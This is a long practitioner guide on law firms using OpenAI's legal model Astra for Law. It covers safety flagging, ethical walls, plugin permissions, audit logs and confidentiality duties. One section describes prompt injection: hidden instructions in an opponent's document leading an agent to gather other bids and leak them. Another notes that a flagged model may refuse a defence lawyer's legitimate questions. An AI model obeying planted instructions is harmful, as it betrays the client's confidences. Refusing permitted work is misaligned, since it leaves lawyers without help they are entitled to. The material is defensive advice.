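Criminal defence is a hard case for all of these arrangements because lawyers have legitimate reasons to handle material that looks dangerous. Suppose a lawyer represents a man accused of writing ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The case file contains the program's source code and messages threatening to hurt an employee of the victim. The lawyer asks Astra for Law to explain what the code does and put the threats in date order.

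OpenAI doesn't appear to publish the thresholds for its flags, so nobody outside the company can confidently predict the result. The code seems likelier to be flagged than the messages, since OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful cyber activity for this model. The wording of the request may also matter. It is ordinary for a defence team to ask what a program does. Asking the model to make the program run is closer to what a criminal would ask, although a defence expert might need a working copy to test the prosecution's account.

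The messages describe threats that someone has already made, and the lawyer isn't asking for help with violence. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles dangerous requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses harmless ones less often. It attributes part of the improvement to cases where the danger comes from the wider context and not from an explicit request. That could help this lawyer if the model recognises a criminal case file, or hurt if it treats malware and threats in one file as a sign of a planned attack. OpenAI's overview doesn't give separate results for legal work.

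What OpenAI's staff could see after a flag depends on how the lawyer reached the model:

| Route | What checks the file | What OpenAI's staff could see after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise on ordinary terms | Automated systems | The chat, if one of the permitted reasons applies |
| ChatGPT Enterprise with the exclusion | Automated systems | Not the chat, by default; the exceptions are unclear |
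| API with ZDR | Automated systems, one request at a time | A limited safety signal |
| API with ZDR and Private Safety Processing, where available | Automated systems, across related requests | The category and severity of the alert |

Even an alert without content can reveal something about a client. If a two-person criminal practice has one client accused of hacking, an alert marked as serious malware activity almost certainly concerns that client. OpenAI would learn very little from it, but the firm shouldn't tell the client that OpenAI learns nothing.

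If the lawyer works in a product such as Harvey, OpenAI would presumably send the full alert to the software company, whose staff might then read about the case file even though nobody at OpenAI can. The firm's contract with the software company should specify who receives these alerts and how quickly they must tell the firm.

The lawyer's work could stop if the model refuses to continue. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to be more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high risk, and to extend that caution to more subjects that have both legitimate and harmful uses. If questions about the ransomware led to such a flag, the model might refuse this lawyer's questions while answering the same ones from a colleague. It isn't clear how long a flag lasts, whether it can apply to a whole firm, or whether OpenAI tells the user about it.

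OpenAI might also act against the account. Its preview of Private Safety Processing refers to "enforcement" without defining it, and suspension is an obvious possibility. A suspended API account could affect every lawyer whose work runs through it. Either problem would be serious in the week before a trial, so the firm should have another way to do the work, such as a forensic expert with separate tools.

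Appealing is more awkward for a lawyer than for most customers, because the best evidence that the use was legitimate is the case file, which the lawyer can't simply send to OpenAI. The appeal could start with what the court record already shows, such as the charge and the lawyer's appearance for the defendant. But the duty of confidentiality can cover public facts too, so even this may need the client's permission. Before uploading anything, a firm that takes hacking cases could ask whether admission to Trusted Access for law changes how OpenAI's systems treat malware in a case file. OpenAI doesn't appear to have addressed that publicly.

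### Engineers and subcontractors inside the firm

Some OpenAI staff see a firm's material because the firm has invited them in. Riley reports that embedded OpenAI engineers worked on the agreement analyser at Sullivan & Cromwell, on deal diligence at Ropes & Gray, and on a tool for Cooley. Diligence means checking a company's contracts and records before a client buys or invests in it, so testing a diligence tool realistically requires realistic documents.

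The exclusion from human review probably doesn't cover an engineer looking at documents on the firm's own systems, so the firm has to limit what engineers see there. It could give them invented contracts, or papers from old deals with the identifying details removed, and have its own staff run the finished tool on live matters. It should also ask where an engineer has worked before and will work next, because someone who has seen one side's negotiating playbook could be building a tool for the other side's lawyers a few months later.

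OpenAI also uses outside companies for this kind of work and publishes the security terms they must accept. Its *Professional services security measures* (2026), last updated on June 26, covers subcontractors that provide professional services to OpenAI or on its behalf. The terms aren't specific to law firms and don't bind OpenAI's own engineers. They appear to be written mainly for people working on customer projects, so they may not cover the contractors who reportedly read ChatGPT conversations.

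At least 15 days before a project starts, the subcontractor must give OpenAI a list of everyone who will work on it or have access to confidential data. Each person must pass an identity check at the highest of the three levels in the US government's standard, or an equivalent that OpenAI approves. The subcontractor must also search criminal records everywhere the person has lived or worked in the past seven years, as far as the law allows, and check sanctions lists. Everyone assigned to the project must be under a written duty of confidentiality.

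The rules on data would suit many law firms. A subcontractor may not move data out of a customer's systems without the customer's written approval. If the customer agrees, the subcontractor must write a plan stating where the data will go, how long it will stay there and how the subcontractor will delete it. Staff may not use personal email or storage for confidential data, and may use only employer-managed devices, unless OpenAI approves an exception. The subcontractor must review access at least quarterly and keep security logs for at least a year.

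A law firm should still look closely at the retention rule. The default period for "Confidential Data" is seven years, while the subcontractor keeps "Customer Data" only as the plan provides, or only for as long as the work requires or as OpenAI or the customer approves. A client's documents should count as customer data, but an engineer's notes about how a firm negotiates might not. A separate agreement between OpenAI and the subcontractor defines the terms. The firm can avoid a dispute over which category applies by setting a deletion date for both.

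To protect OpenAI from conflicts of interest, the staffing rules bar subcontractor staff from doing similar work for another AI lab at the same time unless OpenAI agrees. They have no similar rule for staff who work for two law firms on opposite sides of a deal. However, where OpenAI has to follow a customer's own policies, it must pass them on to the subcontractor, which must comply. A law firm could therefore write its conflict rules into its agreement with OpenAI, including a ban on assigning the same person to both the firm and a named opponent's lawyers.

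The subcontractor must tell OpenAI about a security incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. It may not tell the affected customer unless OpenAI directs it to or the law requires it, and OpenAI controls the timing and content of notices unless the law requires otherwise. The 24-hour deadline therefore doesn't guarantee that a law firm will hear about a leak within a day. To get prompt warning, the firm needs a notice deadline in its own contract with OpenAI that is short enough to leave time to protect the client.

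## Who inside a firm can see which matter

A firm can breach its duties by letting the wrong colleague read a client's memo, even if nobody at OpenAI reads it. Under the comments to the American Bar Association's Model Rules, lawyers in a firm may discuss clients' affairs with each other unless the client has told the firm to keep particular information to particular lawyers. Many firms therefore let most of their lawyers open most files, which helps the lawyers reuse old work and cover for each other.

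Restricting a colleague's access is in one respect harder than blocking an outsider, who should have no access at all. The colleague has a valid login and good reasons to open thousands of documents, and the firm has to block the few that belong to one matter. It also has to block indirect routes to the same information, such as a summary that someone else wrote.

### Conflicts of interest and screening

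A lawyer has a conflict of interest when duties to another client, or the lawyer's own interests, could interfere with serving a client. Under ABA Model Rule 1.10, if one lawyer at a firm cannot take a case because of a conflict, the firm's other lawyers usually cannot take it either.

The rule makes an exception for some conflicts that a lawyer brings from a previous firm. The new firm may take the case if it screens the lawyer in good time, gives her no share of the fee, promptly sends the former client a written notice describing the screen, and certifies on request that it has followed these procedures. Screening means isolating the lawyer from the matter through procedures that adequately protect the information, and the comments to the rules mention denying her access to electronic files. Not every state has adopted the exception.

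Lawyers usually call the barrier an ethical wall, and firms also build walls in situations that the exception doesn't cover. Harvey's examples include a firm that represents both a buyer and a competitor of the buyer's target, and an associate who moves from a team defending a company to a team suing it. If the associate made that move within one firm, a wall alone would probably not be enough under the Model Rules, because the conflict wouldn't come from work at a previous firm. When a wall fails, a court can disqualify the whole firm from the matter, the client can sue for malpractice, and the state bar can discipline the lawyers.

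Most firms combine several tools to enforce their walls, according to Harvey. They check for conflicts with software, mainly from Intapp, and restrict access to files in a document system such as iManage or NetDocuments. Some also put the two teams on separate floors. Client information can also collect in ChatGPT, so the firm has to extend its walls there.

### What administrators can control in ChatGPT Enterprise

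A ChatGPT Enterprise workspace has its own members, settings and stored material. The consultancy IntuitionLabs lists single sign-on among Enterprise's features, which means the firm's own login system confirms who a person is. Enterprise can also add and remove accounts automatically to match the firm's staff directory. These measures keep out strangers and former employees, but not a current lawyer whom an ethical wall bars from a matter.

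Several settings then determine what a member can do. OpenAI's *Managing members, workspace roles, and seats in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* distinguishes seat types, which control the products a person can open, from built-in roles, which control what the person can administer. Workspace defaults and custom roles control which features the person can use. A firm might create a custom role for its litigators that includes web search and the Everlaw plugin, then assign it to a group.

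An ethical wall needs a prohibition that overrides any permission, which is difficult to build from custom roles. According to OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT*, a member who has several ordinary roles keeps a permission if any one of them grants it. "Off" in one role therefore means only that this role doesn't grant the permission. Suppose a firm gives a new partner a role called "Screened", which turns off the plugin for its document system. If she also belongs to the corporate group, whose role turns the plugin on, she can still use it.

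Lockdown Mode overrides ordinary roles and can restrict features that use a network, including live web search, deep research and some plugins. But applying it to a partner who is barred from one matter would restrict her use of those features for every client, and she could still paste text from that matter into an ordinary chat.

Administrators can also change more people's access than they intended. OpenAI's *Managing groups and group managers in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* explains that editing a role affects every group that shares it.

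Workspace owners can choose which roles may use a model. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* notes that Enterprise access to the model was off by default at launch. Once OpenAI has admitted a firm through Trusted Access, the firm could presumably limit Astra for Law to lawyers who have completed its training. Those lawyers could use it on any client's work, even if the client forbids AI.

A shared project is the closest equivalent to a legal matter in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT*, an Enterprise project can hold 40 files and 100 collaborators, and its chats can't draw on conversations outside it. The owner invites people with either "chat" or "edit" access. OpenAI doesn't describe any check of these invitations against a firm's conflicts records, so the owner has to make sure to invite the right people. People with edit access can also invite others, but an OpenAI Academy training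 page lists this as something only owners can do, so a firm may want to test it in its own workspace.

Administrators can also limit the content that some plugins reach. For example, they can block whole SharePoint sites or shared Google drives, and exclude SharePoint files and Outlook messages with a chosen sensitivity label. The Outlook setting doesn't check the labels inside attachments. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes these limits for Google Drive, SharePoint, Microsoft Teams and Outlook, but not for iManage or NetDocuments.

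| Control | What the firm sets it by | Can it separate one matter from another? |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Person | No |
| Seat types and custom roles | Person or group | No |
| Model access | Workspace or role | No |
| Plugin access | Workspace or role | Only if the plugin reaches a single matter |
| Content limits | Site, drive, team or label | Partly; they can keep a matter out of ChatGPT, apparently for everyone |
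| Shared projects | Invited person or group | Yes, if the invitation list is correct |
| Permissions in the document system | Person and matter | Yes, for files in that system |

### The Latham & Watkins work

Latham & Watkins and OpenAI appear to be working on this gap in the project on permissions, ethical walls and client instructions that Riley reported. Neither seems to have published a design, but the limits of the existing controls suggest that the software would have to connect each chat and file to a matter and check the firm's current walls before fetching anything. A wall would have to override any role that allowed access. It would also have to cover old chats and saved memories, because firms sometimes discover a conflict halfway through a matter.

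As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have released any of this, either with its November update to Astra for Law or separately. Some firms may be testing a version privately. The word "design" could mean that the project will produce software, or advice on configuring the tools firms already have.

### How a plugin passes on a user's permissions

For now, a firm has to rely mostly on its document system to control who can see each matter. Firms typically organise iManage and NetDocuments by client and matter, with a list of who may open each matter's files. A plugin can apply the same restrictions by searching under the lawyer's own account.

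In a typical connection between ChatGPT and a firm's document system, a lawyer logs in to the document system and approves ChatGPT's access. The system then issues a token that lets ChatGPT make requests on her behalf. When she asks a question, ChatGPT sends a search with the token, and the document system returns only material she could open herself. If the firm later blocks her from a matter, her next search should exclude it. ChatGPT's own settings can narrow her access further, but they can't open anything the document system blocks.

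Some plugins instead use a connection that an administrator manages for the whole workspace. OpenAI writes that source permissions still apply, but what a lawyer can see depends on whose permissions the document system checks. If every request arrives under one account that can open every matter, the document system may be unable to tell which lawyer made the request.

Ambrogi's list of plugins doesn't specify which kind of connection NetDocuments uses. His site also carries a September 21 press release in which iManage promises "governed" AI work in ChatGPT Enterprise. That may mean the plugin follows iManage's existing permissions. To check, a firm could have a lawyer who is walled off from a matter use the plugin to search for an unusual phrase in a harmless test document filed there. The firm should repeat the test after any change to the connection.

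### How information gets around a wall

Permissions in a document system protect the stored file but not text taken from it. If a lawyer copies a paragraph from a board paper into a ChatGPT project, everyone in that project can read it, including people who aren't on the original file's access list. The same happens if ChatGPT summarises the paper and the lawyer saves the summary as a project source.

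Shared projects can also admit people unintentionally. An owner can create a link that lets any member of the workspace join, and removing all the current collaborators doesn't disable the link. If the owner invites a group, people who join the group later can open the project once they have its address. A lawyer who leaves a project can save a copy of her own chats, so a firm that discovers a conflict should remove her itself instead of asking her to leave. It should also check for copies she made earlier.

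In an Enterprise workspace, chats outside projects can't refer to each other, but they can use the user's saved memories. These memories are tied to the user rather than the matter, so a detail saved from one client's matter could influence the same lawyer's work for another. Shared projects can't use personal memories. To keep them out of a private project, the user has to choose project-only memory, and no setting applies it to every project at once. OpenAI Academy suggests project-only memory for client accounts and sensitive projects.

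A search index needs its own protection because it contains text from the files it covers. The software that builds the index often reads documents through an account with very broad access. It must then filter each lawyer's results and update those filters when the firm changes an ethical wall. If the updates run overnight, a lawyer blocked from a matter at noon could still find it that afternoon.

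Intapp says the most common failure is that a firm sets up a wall in one system and nobody checks that it covers the others. It adds that firms often give AI tools broad permission to query their systems so that the tools can work efficiently. Intapp sells software for managing walls and benefits from this warning, but the risk is real for any firm with several connected systems. For example, if an IT manager's account can open every file and the manager connects it to ChatGPT to test a plugin, an ordinary question could bring back documents from both sides of a deal.

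Skills, which are sets of instructions for a task, can reveal client information too. Once a firm enables a plugin that contains only skills, other eligible members can use it even if their role shows it as disabled. A skill for reviewing one client's contracts might include the lowest price that client will accept, so it shouldn't go into a skills-only plugin.

### One question at a firm with two bidders

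Suppose a pension fund and a shipping group both want to buy a port operator, and both ask the same law firm for advice. The screening exception in Rule 1.10 doesn't apply, because neither conflict came from a lawyer's previous firm. Under the Model Rules, the firm would at least have to reasonably believe that it could serve both clients properly, and get each one's informed consent in writing. If the fund refused to let the firm mention the fund's bid, the firm couldn't ask the shipping group for consent. Suppose both agree, on condition that separate teams work behind an ethical wall.

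An associate on the fund's team asks ChatGPT how much other bidders might pay for the port operator. She expects an estimate based on public information. The best answer is in a board paper that the shipping group has given the other team. Her question goes through these checks:

1. Single sign-on confirms that she works at the firm, as do the shipping group's lawyers.
2. Her role allows her to use Astra for Law. The other team has the same role.
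3. She is working in the fund's shared project, so ChatGPT can't draw on chats or files from the shipping group's project.
4. Her role also allows the document plugin. ChatGPT may ask her to confirm before it searches outside the project, and she agrees because she wants the firm's research on ports.
5. The plugin searches under her own account. The document system blocks her from the shipping group's matter, so the board paper does not appear.
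6. ChatGPT also searches the firm's time records through another plugin. The firm forgot to extend the wall to that system, and the search finds an entry that reads "revise loan terms for higher offer".
7. ChatGPT uses the entry in its answer, which stays in the project for the rest of the fund's team to read.

The wall protected the board paper, but the fund's lawyers now know that the shipping group may raise its bid. Deleting the answer wouldn't make them forget it, and the firm might have to stop acting for one or both clients.

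Ambrogi also lists a plugin from the software company Litera that answers questions about a firm's experience, relationships and people. Like time records, it poses a risk, because a search for lawyers who know the port industry could reveal that a colleague is working on a rival bid. Before the two teams start work, the firm would need to test every connected system with an account from each team.

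The firm could also put the two teams in separate ChatGPT workspaces. Each workspace has its own members and resources, so a project link shared by mistake in one wouldn't give people in the other access. The firm would still have to enforce the wall in any outside system that both workspaces can reach.

### Agents that act on documents

An agent can breach a wall by saving a document in the wrong place. If the associate asks it to file the fund's draft offer and the agent chooses a folder the whole firm can open, the shipping group's lawyers may find the draft.

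GPT-6 Astra can also use the same applications as a lawyer, including those without an API. When it does, it could presumably reach any file the logged-in person can access. Companies can restrict it to approved websites and desktop applications, manage its uploads and downloads, and require a person's approval before consequential actions.

An administrator can choose when ChatGPT must ask for approval to use a plugin. One setting lets it read without approval but requires approval before it changes anything. This helps prevent damage to files, but reading alone can breach an ethical wall. "Always ask" gives the lawyer a chance to stop a search, although someone who sees dozens of requests a day may start approving them without looking. These settings apply to ChatGPT conversations. For Workspace Agents, which an organisation's members can build for particular tasks, the builder sets the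 approval rules, so a firm has to review each agent separately.

ChatGPT Work, one of the products in which GPT-6 Astra carries out tasks, isn't available in projects with project-only memory, which include all shared projects. A lawyer who wants to use ChatGPT Work on a matter therefore has to work outside the shared project that keeps the matter's chats separate. Administrators can allow or block local and cloud tasks by role, and OpenAI advises checking both settings for every role before adding many users.

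### What the 89% figure leaves out

OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but does not say how often the older model produced them. The reduction could mean a drop from 400 failures per 1,000 tasks to 44, or from 10 to about one. A firm would be far more willing to use an agent that fails about once in 1,000 tasks than one that fails 44 times.

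The 74.7% figure for Claude Fable 5.1 means that model failed at about 43% of GPT-5.6 Sol's rate. The 89% figure therefore looks large partly because OpenAI compared its new model with one that did much worse than a competitor's.

OpenAI chose difficult tasks for the test, so failures should be less common in routine work. But its figure combines different kinds of mistake, so most of the improvement could have come from the model deleting data less often, with little change in how often it exposed information. The figure also doesn't reflect how serious each mistake was. OpenAI ran the test during GPT-6 Astra's training and has since updated Astra for Law, so the current version may do better or worse.

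OpenAI reports that extra confirmation and automated review improved the results further, but doesn't say by how much. A firm could learn more by running a trial on invented matters and counting how often the agent opens or saves something on the wrong side of an ethical wall. If the agent made no mistakes in 300 varied tasks, its true error rate on similar tasks would probably be below about 1%. A firm that runs thousands of tasks a year could still have several breaches at that rate.

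### Hidden instructions in documents

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions for an AI model in material the model will read. The instructions might be in white text on a white page, or in a part of the file that people rarely open. The model might treat them as a request from the user. Law firms are exposed to this attack because they constantly receive documents from opponents and strangers.

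In the port sale, a document from outside the firm could contain a hidden instruction to search for other bids and include them in the summary. If the agent followed the instruction, it might put confidential information into a document that the associate then sends to the seller. The attacker wouldn't need an account at the firm, because the agent would be using the associate's.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, but this is another relative result, and OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards don't eliminate the risk. Lockdown Mode can close some network routes through which information might leave. The firm can also limit what a successful attack could reach by giving the agent access only to the matter it is working on. A managing partner whose login gives access to every matter shouldn't use that login to run an agent on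 documents from the other side.

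## Audit records and supervision of AI work

An audit log is a record of who did what in a system, and when. If information gets past an ethical wall, the firm will want logs to work out what happened. ChatGPT and the systems connected to it produce several kinds of record, which help with different questions:

| Record | What someone can learn from it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator's activity log | Who changed a role, a membership or a workspace policy | What anyone asked ChatGPT |
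| Export of conversations | What a lawyer typed and what ChatGPT answered | What the lawyer then did with the answer |
| Record of an agent's actions | Which tools the agent used, and when | Whether the action was right for the client |
| Sources cited in an answer | Which cases or documents the answer refers to | Documents the model read but didn't cite |

Citations can't replace a log of the documents the model read. ChatGPT might read ten documents to answer a question and cite two. A partner checking the legal reasoning mainly needs those two, but someone investigating an ethical wall needs all ten, because the model could have taken a fact from any of them.

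### What ChatGPT Enterprise records

OpenAI provides logs through its Compliance Platform, which sends them to a customer's own security or evidence-gathering software. According to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*, the platform is available to customers of ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, the version for schools and universities. A small firm on the cheaper ChatGPT Business plan does not have access to it.

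Elastic, which makes log-search software, says its connection to the platform can collect records that include administrators' changes, messages between users and ChatGPT, and requests to connected apps with their responses. For Codex, the records include prompts, answers and tool calls, in which the agent uses another program. For Workspace Agents, they include each run and each call to a connected system.

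OpenAI keeps these logs for 30 days and advises customers who want them for longer to download them continuously. Chats have a separate retention period, which is at least 90 days if the firm sets one. Two months after a search, the chat may still be in the associate's account while the log of what the plugin returned has expired.

If a lawyer deletes a chat, its messages should stay in the log until the 30 days end, because OpenAI describes the log as append-only, meaning that it adds entries without changing old ones. A firm ought to test this with a harmless chat before relying on it.

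Only a workspace owner can give someone permission to export conversation messages. Ordinary administrators can grant access to some narrower categories, including app logs. But these logs can include what a connected system returned, so access to them could expose a client's documents.

A complete export also puts every matter's chats in one place. In the port sale, anyone who could search the archive might read both the pension fund's chats and the shipping group's. The firm has to apply its ethical walls to the archive too, and check the terms of any outside company that stores it. OpenAI's exclusion of chats from human review applies to OpenAI's staff, so people at a lawyer's own firm may still be able to read what the lawyer types.

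### Gaps in the records

Plugin records may be incomplete. OpenAI warns that log coverage depends on the app, the product and the workspace's configuration, and tells customers to confirm it for each app. An administrator can run a search through each plugin the firm uses, then check whether the log contains the question and the documents' names and text. ChatGPT for Word, which became generally available on the day OpenAI announced Astra for Law, needs the same test because lawyers do much of their drafting in Word.

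Codex has a larger gap. According to OpenAI's *Governance*, a guide for companies using Codex, the compliance exports cover people who sign in through ChatGPT but not those who connect with an API key, a code that identifies an API account. An engineer at the firm could use a key to run Codex on a client's files, and the export would not record it. OpenAI avoids this by requiring its own staff to log in to Codex through its ChatGPT Enterprise workspace, and a law firm can do the same.

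Codex also has an analytics dashboard that shows how many people use Codex and how much they use it. Its data can be up to 12 hours behind. The dashboard helps a firm manage costs and adoption, but an investigator can't use it to find out what anyone asked.

The API has its own audit log for administrative events. OpenAI's *Audit Logs* gives creating an API key or a project as examples. A firm could use the log to trace who created the key that a piece of software uses, but it would need the software's own records to find out which documents the software sent.

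Logging can also fail unnoticed. OpenAI had no alert for a drop in logging and learned from customers on February 19, 2026, that its systems had failed to record some API audit events. Engineers traced the fault to a missing setting and deployed a fix a little over two hours after opening the incident, then started looking for ways to recover the lost records. An empty log can mean that nothing happened or that recording stopped, so a firm should set its own alert for unusual gaps in its logs.

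Astra for Law doesn't appear to add anything to these features. Riley lists no audit control in the September announcement, and OpenAI's compliance pages describe the logs as a feature of Enterprise and Edu workspaces generally. A firm that already has ChatGPT Enterprise should expect the same logs after it joins Trusted Access, but it should confirm that choosing GPT-6 Astra Law in the model menu doesn't change what the logs include, particularly for searches of the legal index.

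### What Rules 5.1 and 5.3 require

ABA Model Rule 5.1 requires partners and other managing lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that their firm has measures giving reasonable assurance that its lawyers follow the rules of professional conduct. It also requires a lawyer who directly supervises another to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the other lawyer follows those rules.

Rule 5.3 creates similar duties regarding people who aren't lawyers, including paralegals and outside suppliers. Under both rules, a manager or direct supervisor is responsible for someone else's breach if she orders it, knowingly approves it, or learns of it in time to prevent or reduce the harm and fails to take reasonable action.

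The firm's duties don't depend much on whether Rule 5.3 applies to the AI model itself, which lawyers can argue about because a model isn't a person. The comments to the rule list an internet service that stores client information as an example of outside help that lawyers must oversee. ABA Formal Opinion 512, issued in 2024, also applies the supervisory duties to generative AI tools. Under the opinion, managers should set clear policies on permitted use, and supervisors should make reasonable efforts to see that people comply.

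A firm can use logs to supervise AI work, for example by searching them for work for clients who forbid AI, or by reading a sample of chats to see whether lawyers follow its policy. But if the firm collects alerts, someone has to read and act on them. A partner who ignores an alert about a breach may be in a worse position than one who never received it.

A log doesn't show that a lawyer reviewed the work. Suppose an associate asks Astra for Law whether a pension fund needs a regulator's approval to buy a port operator. She forwards the answer to a partner at 5:00, and he emails it to the client at 5:02. The firm's records would contain the question, the answer and both emails. They wouldn't show whether either lawyer read the statute the answer cites, though the two-minute gap would suggest that the partner didn't.

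Astra for Law failed 92 of the 200 research questions in its launch test. Even a perfect audit log would have recorded those failures without correcting them, so the model's work still needs review.

To review an answer properly, a lawyer has to read the authorities, check that they support the conclusion and are still good law, and consider what the answer omits. Under Opinion 512, the amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task. OpenAI also offers an automated review of tool calls that may be unsafe or unauthorised, such as one that deletes a folder, but this review doesn't check whether the agent's legal advice is right.

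Some supervisors will know less about the tool than the people they supervise. Thomson Reuters' *AI Guide for Legal Professionals Foundational Overview* (2026) describes large differences in AI use between firms, practice areas and individual lawyers. A partner who rarely uses ChatGPT might not know that its answer to an associate could include text from another matter, so partners need training too.

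### How Gilbert + Tobin describes its supervision

Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian firm not bound by the Model Rules, offers an example of what managers can put in place. OpenAI (2026) published an account of the firm's project as a customer story on September 1, before it announced Astra for Law. OpenAI chose the customer and had a commercial reason to present the project as a success.

The firm gave ChatGPT Enterprise to its operations teams first, then to other departments and parts of the legal practice. It issued guidance on approved tasks and on how employees should review the results. Its lawyers use ChatGPT for operational work, while the firm uses approved products such as Harvey for legal-specific work. The account is therefore weak evidence about supervising legal advice from Astra for Law.

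As of June 2026, people were actively using 87% of the ChatGPT accounts that the firm had enabled, more than twice its typical rate for other tools. OpenAI doesn't give the number of accounts, so they could cover most of the firm or a small part of it. The figure also measures only adoption, so it doesn't show whether anyone checked the answers.

Gilbert + Tobin's conflict checks are a better test of supervision. The firm used Codex to help build a process that researches selected conflict, identity and money-laundering questions and writes a report for a person to approve. OpenAI reports that these checks now take about five minutes, down from three to eight hours. It is unclear whether the five minutes include the human review.

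A reviewer may have very little time to look for a missing company or a misspelt name, and a missed conflict could leave the firm acting for both sides without an information barrier. OpenAI's figures show that conflict checks became faster, but not whether they became more or less reliable, because OpenAI gives no error rate for the old process or the new one. The firm could find out by having people repeat a random sample of the checks by hand.

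Codex also prepared what OpenAI calls "audit reports" covering 300 entities, which saved a day of manual work. These were reports the firm needed to produce, not records of how its people used AI. OpenAI's account doesn't mention which logs the firm keeps.

### Investigating a document from the wrong matter

In the port sale, the document system blocked the pension fund's team from the shipping group's board paper. Suppose the plugin had instead used one shared account with access to every matter. An associate on the fund's team asks ChatGPT about likely bids, and it returns the board paper. She reports it the next morning.

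The firm should choose an investigator from outside both teams, because that person will have to see the board paper. The investigator should turn off the plugin, close access to the project and tell the associate not to delete anything. The firm also needs to export the logs before the 30 days run out.

The investigator would then collect these records:

| Question | Records to collect | What may be missing |
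|---|---|---|
| What did the search return? | The app log from ChatGPT and the access log from the document system | The text of the document, if the plugin's log coverage is limited |
| What did ChatGPT do with it? | The conversation export, project files and any saved memories | Text the associate copied elsewhere |
| Who saw it? | The project's member list, sharing links and later chats, plus interviews | Proof that a particular member read the answer |
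| Did it reach the fund? | Emails, drafts, shared folders, call notes and interviews | Anything someone said aloud |
| Why did the wall fail? | The administrator's log, the plugin's settings and the history of the document system's permissions | Changes from before the firm began saving its logs |

Because the plugin connects through a shared account, the document system's log would probably show that this account opened the board paper at 4:12 p.m., but not that the associate was using it. The investigator would have to match that time against the associate's chat, and the match might be uncertain if several lawyers were using the plugin at the time. This is another reason to prefer connections that use each lawyer's own account.

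Anyone who belonged to the project at the time could have opened the chat and seen the answer. The investigator should copy the current membership list immediately, because OpenAI's logs may not preserve a full history of who belonged to each project. Members' later questions may also show who saw the answer, since a lawyer who asked ChatGPT to model a bid just above the shipping group's figure had almost certainly seen it.

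ChatGPT's records can't show whether the information reached the fund, because the associate might have typed the figure into an email or mentioned it on a call. The investigator also has to search the firm's other systems and ask the people involved. If the searches find nothing, the firm can truthfully tell the shipping group only that it found no evidence of a disclosure, not that none occurred.

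If the associate said nothing and the firm discovered the search seven weeks later, the firm would have lost the app log unless it had already downloaded a copy. The chat might still exist, but it might contain only ChatGPT's summary, so the investigator would have to guess which pages the model had read.

### Keeping little and proving much

A firm that uses the API with zero data retention (ZDR) would have to rely almost entirely on its own records in an investigation, so its software must save anything the firm may later need. But every extra copy adds to what the firm could lose or have to hand over.

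As a compromise, a firm could log the lawyer, the matter, the time and the identity of each document the search returned, without saving the text. That log would show that the associate's search returned the board paper, but it wouldn't help much if a client later accused the firm of passing on a wrong answer without checking it. For work that lawyers rely on, the firm could keep the question, the answer and a short note by the reviewer in the matter file, and delete the rest on a fixed schedule.

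Archiving logs can also cause a firm to break its promises to clients. If a firm agrees to delete a client's material within 30 days but downloads every ChatGPT log and keeps the logs for seven years, the client's text will remain in the archive. The deletion schedule has to cover the logs, which is easier if each entry includes a matter number.

A litigation hold, which is an instruction to stop deleting material that may be relevant to a legal dispute, can override that schedule. In US federal courts, the duty to preserve evidence begins when a party reasonably anticipates litigation, which may be well before anyone sues. If the firm expects the shipping group to sue over the board paper, it has to keep the related chats and logs.

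OpenAI lists legal holds among the uses of its compliance integrations. ChatGPT's retention period applies to the whole workspace, but a hold might cover only five lawyers. The firm can export those lawyers' chats immediately, tell them in writing not to delete anything, and keep downloading new entries while the hold lasts.

The duty to preserve generally covers records that exist, so a firm that adopted ZDR years earlier for security reasons shouldn't be at fault merely because OpenAI has no copy. Turning ZDR on a week after receiving a complaint would look much worse. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), a court can act if a party fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic information and, as a result, loses information that can't be restored or replaced. The court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. If the party intended to deprive the other side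 of the information, the court can tell the jury to presume that it was unfavourable, or decide the case against that party.

A client's own lawsuit can trigger a hold too. Courts often treat a client's files at its law firm as under the client's control, so the client may have to make the firm preserve them. The other side can then request relevant records in discovery, when the parties exchange evidence. Privilege or work-product protection may let the client withhold some of the AI records, but the firm still has to preserve them while a court decides.

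## The duty of confidentiality and client consent

When a lawyer puts a client's memo into Astra for Law, she sends it to another company, and the duty of confidentiality requires her to have a justification. The American Bar Association's *Rule 1.6* lists seven exceptions to the duty, such as preventing a death, obeying a court order or defending the lawyer against the client's accusations. None of them covers sending a memo to a software company to save time, so a firm has to rely on implied authority or the client's informed consent.

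### Whether implied authority covers an AI supplier

Implied authority lets a lawyer disclose information when appropriate for carrying out the client's work. Comment 5 to the rule, in the version North Dakota Courts publish, gives the example of admitting a fact that nobody can properly dispute. The client's instructions can limit this authority, and so can "special circumstances", which the comment doesn't define.

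The comment doesn't mention vendors, and guidance on them is divided. The Illinois ARDC notes in its guide to AI that lawyers have not usually needed consent to process client information through an outside vendor, and considers it plausible that the same will hold for AI tools. On this view, OpenAI resembles a cloud storage company. But the ABA was stricter about outsourced legal work in Formal Opinion 08-451 (2008). It concluded that implied authority doesn't extend to outside people whom the firm can't effectively supervise, so typical outsourcing needs the client's informed consent.

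Astra for Law resembles both an outsourced lawyer and a storage service. It drafts and analyses as an outsourced lawyer would, but an outsourced lawyer is a person who learns the client's secrets and might later work for an opponent. If nobody at OpenAI reads a firm's memo, the comparison with storage seems closer. The exclusion from human review therefore supports the argument that the firm has implied authority, and that argument is weaker if the firm can't confirm that the exclusion covers its account.

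Rule 1.6(c) requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to prevent leaks and break-ins. A lawyer who made those efforts hasn't breached the rule even if a leak occurs. The Washington State Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Tools in Law Practice* (2025) adds that a lawyer can violate the wider rule without meaning to reveal anything, if she intended the act that revealed it. If she pastes a memo into a personal ChatGPT account, it is no defence that she thought the account was private.

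### The five factors in comment 18

Comment 18 lists five factors for judging whether a firm's efforts were reasonable, though others can count too.

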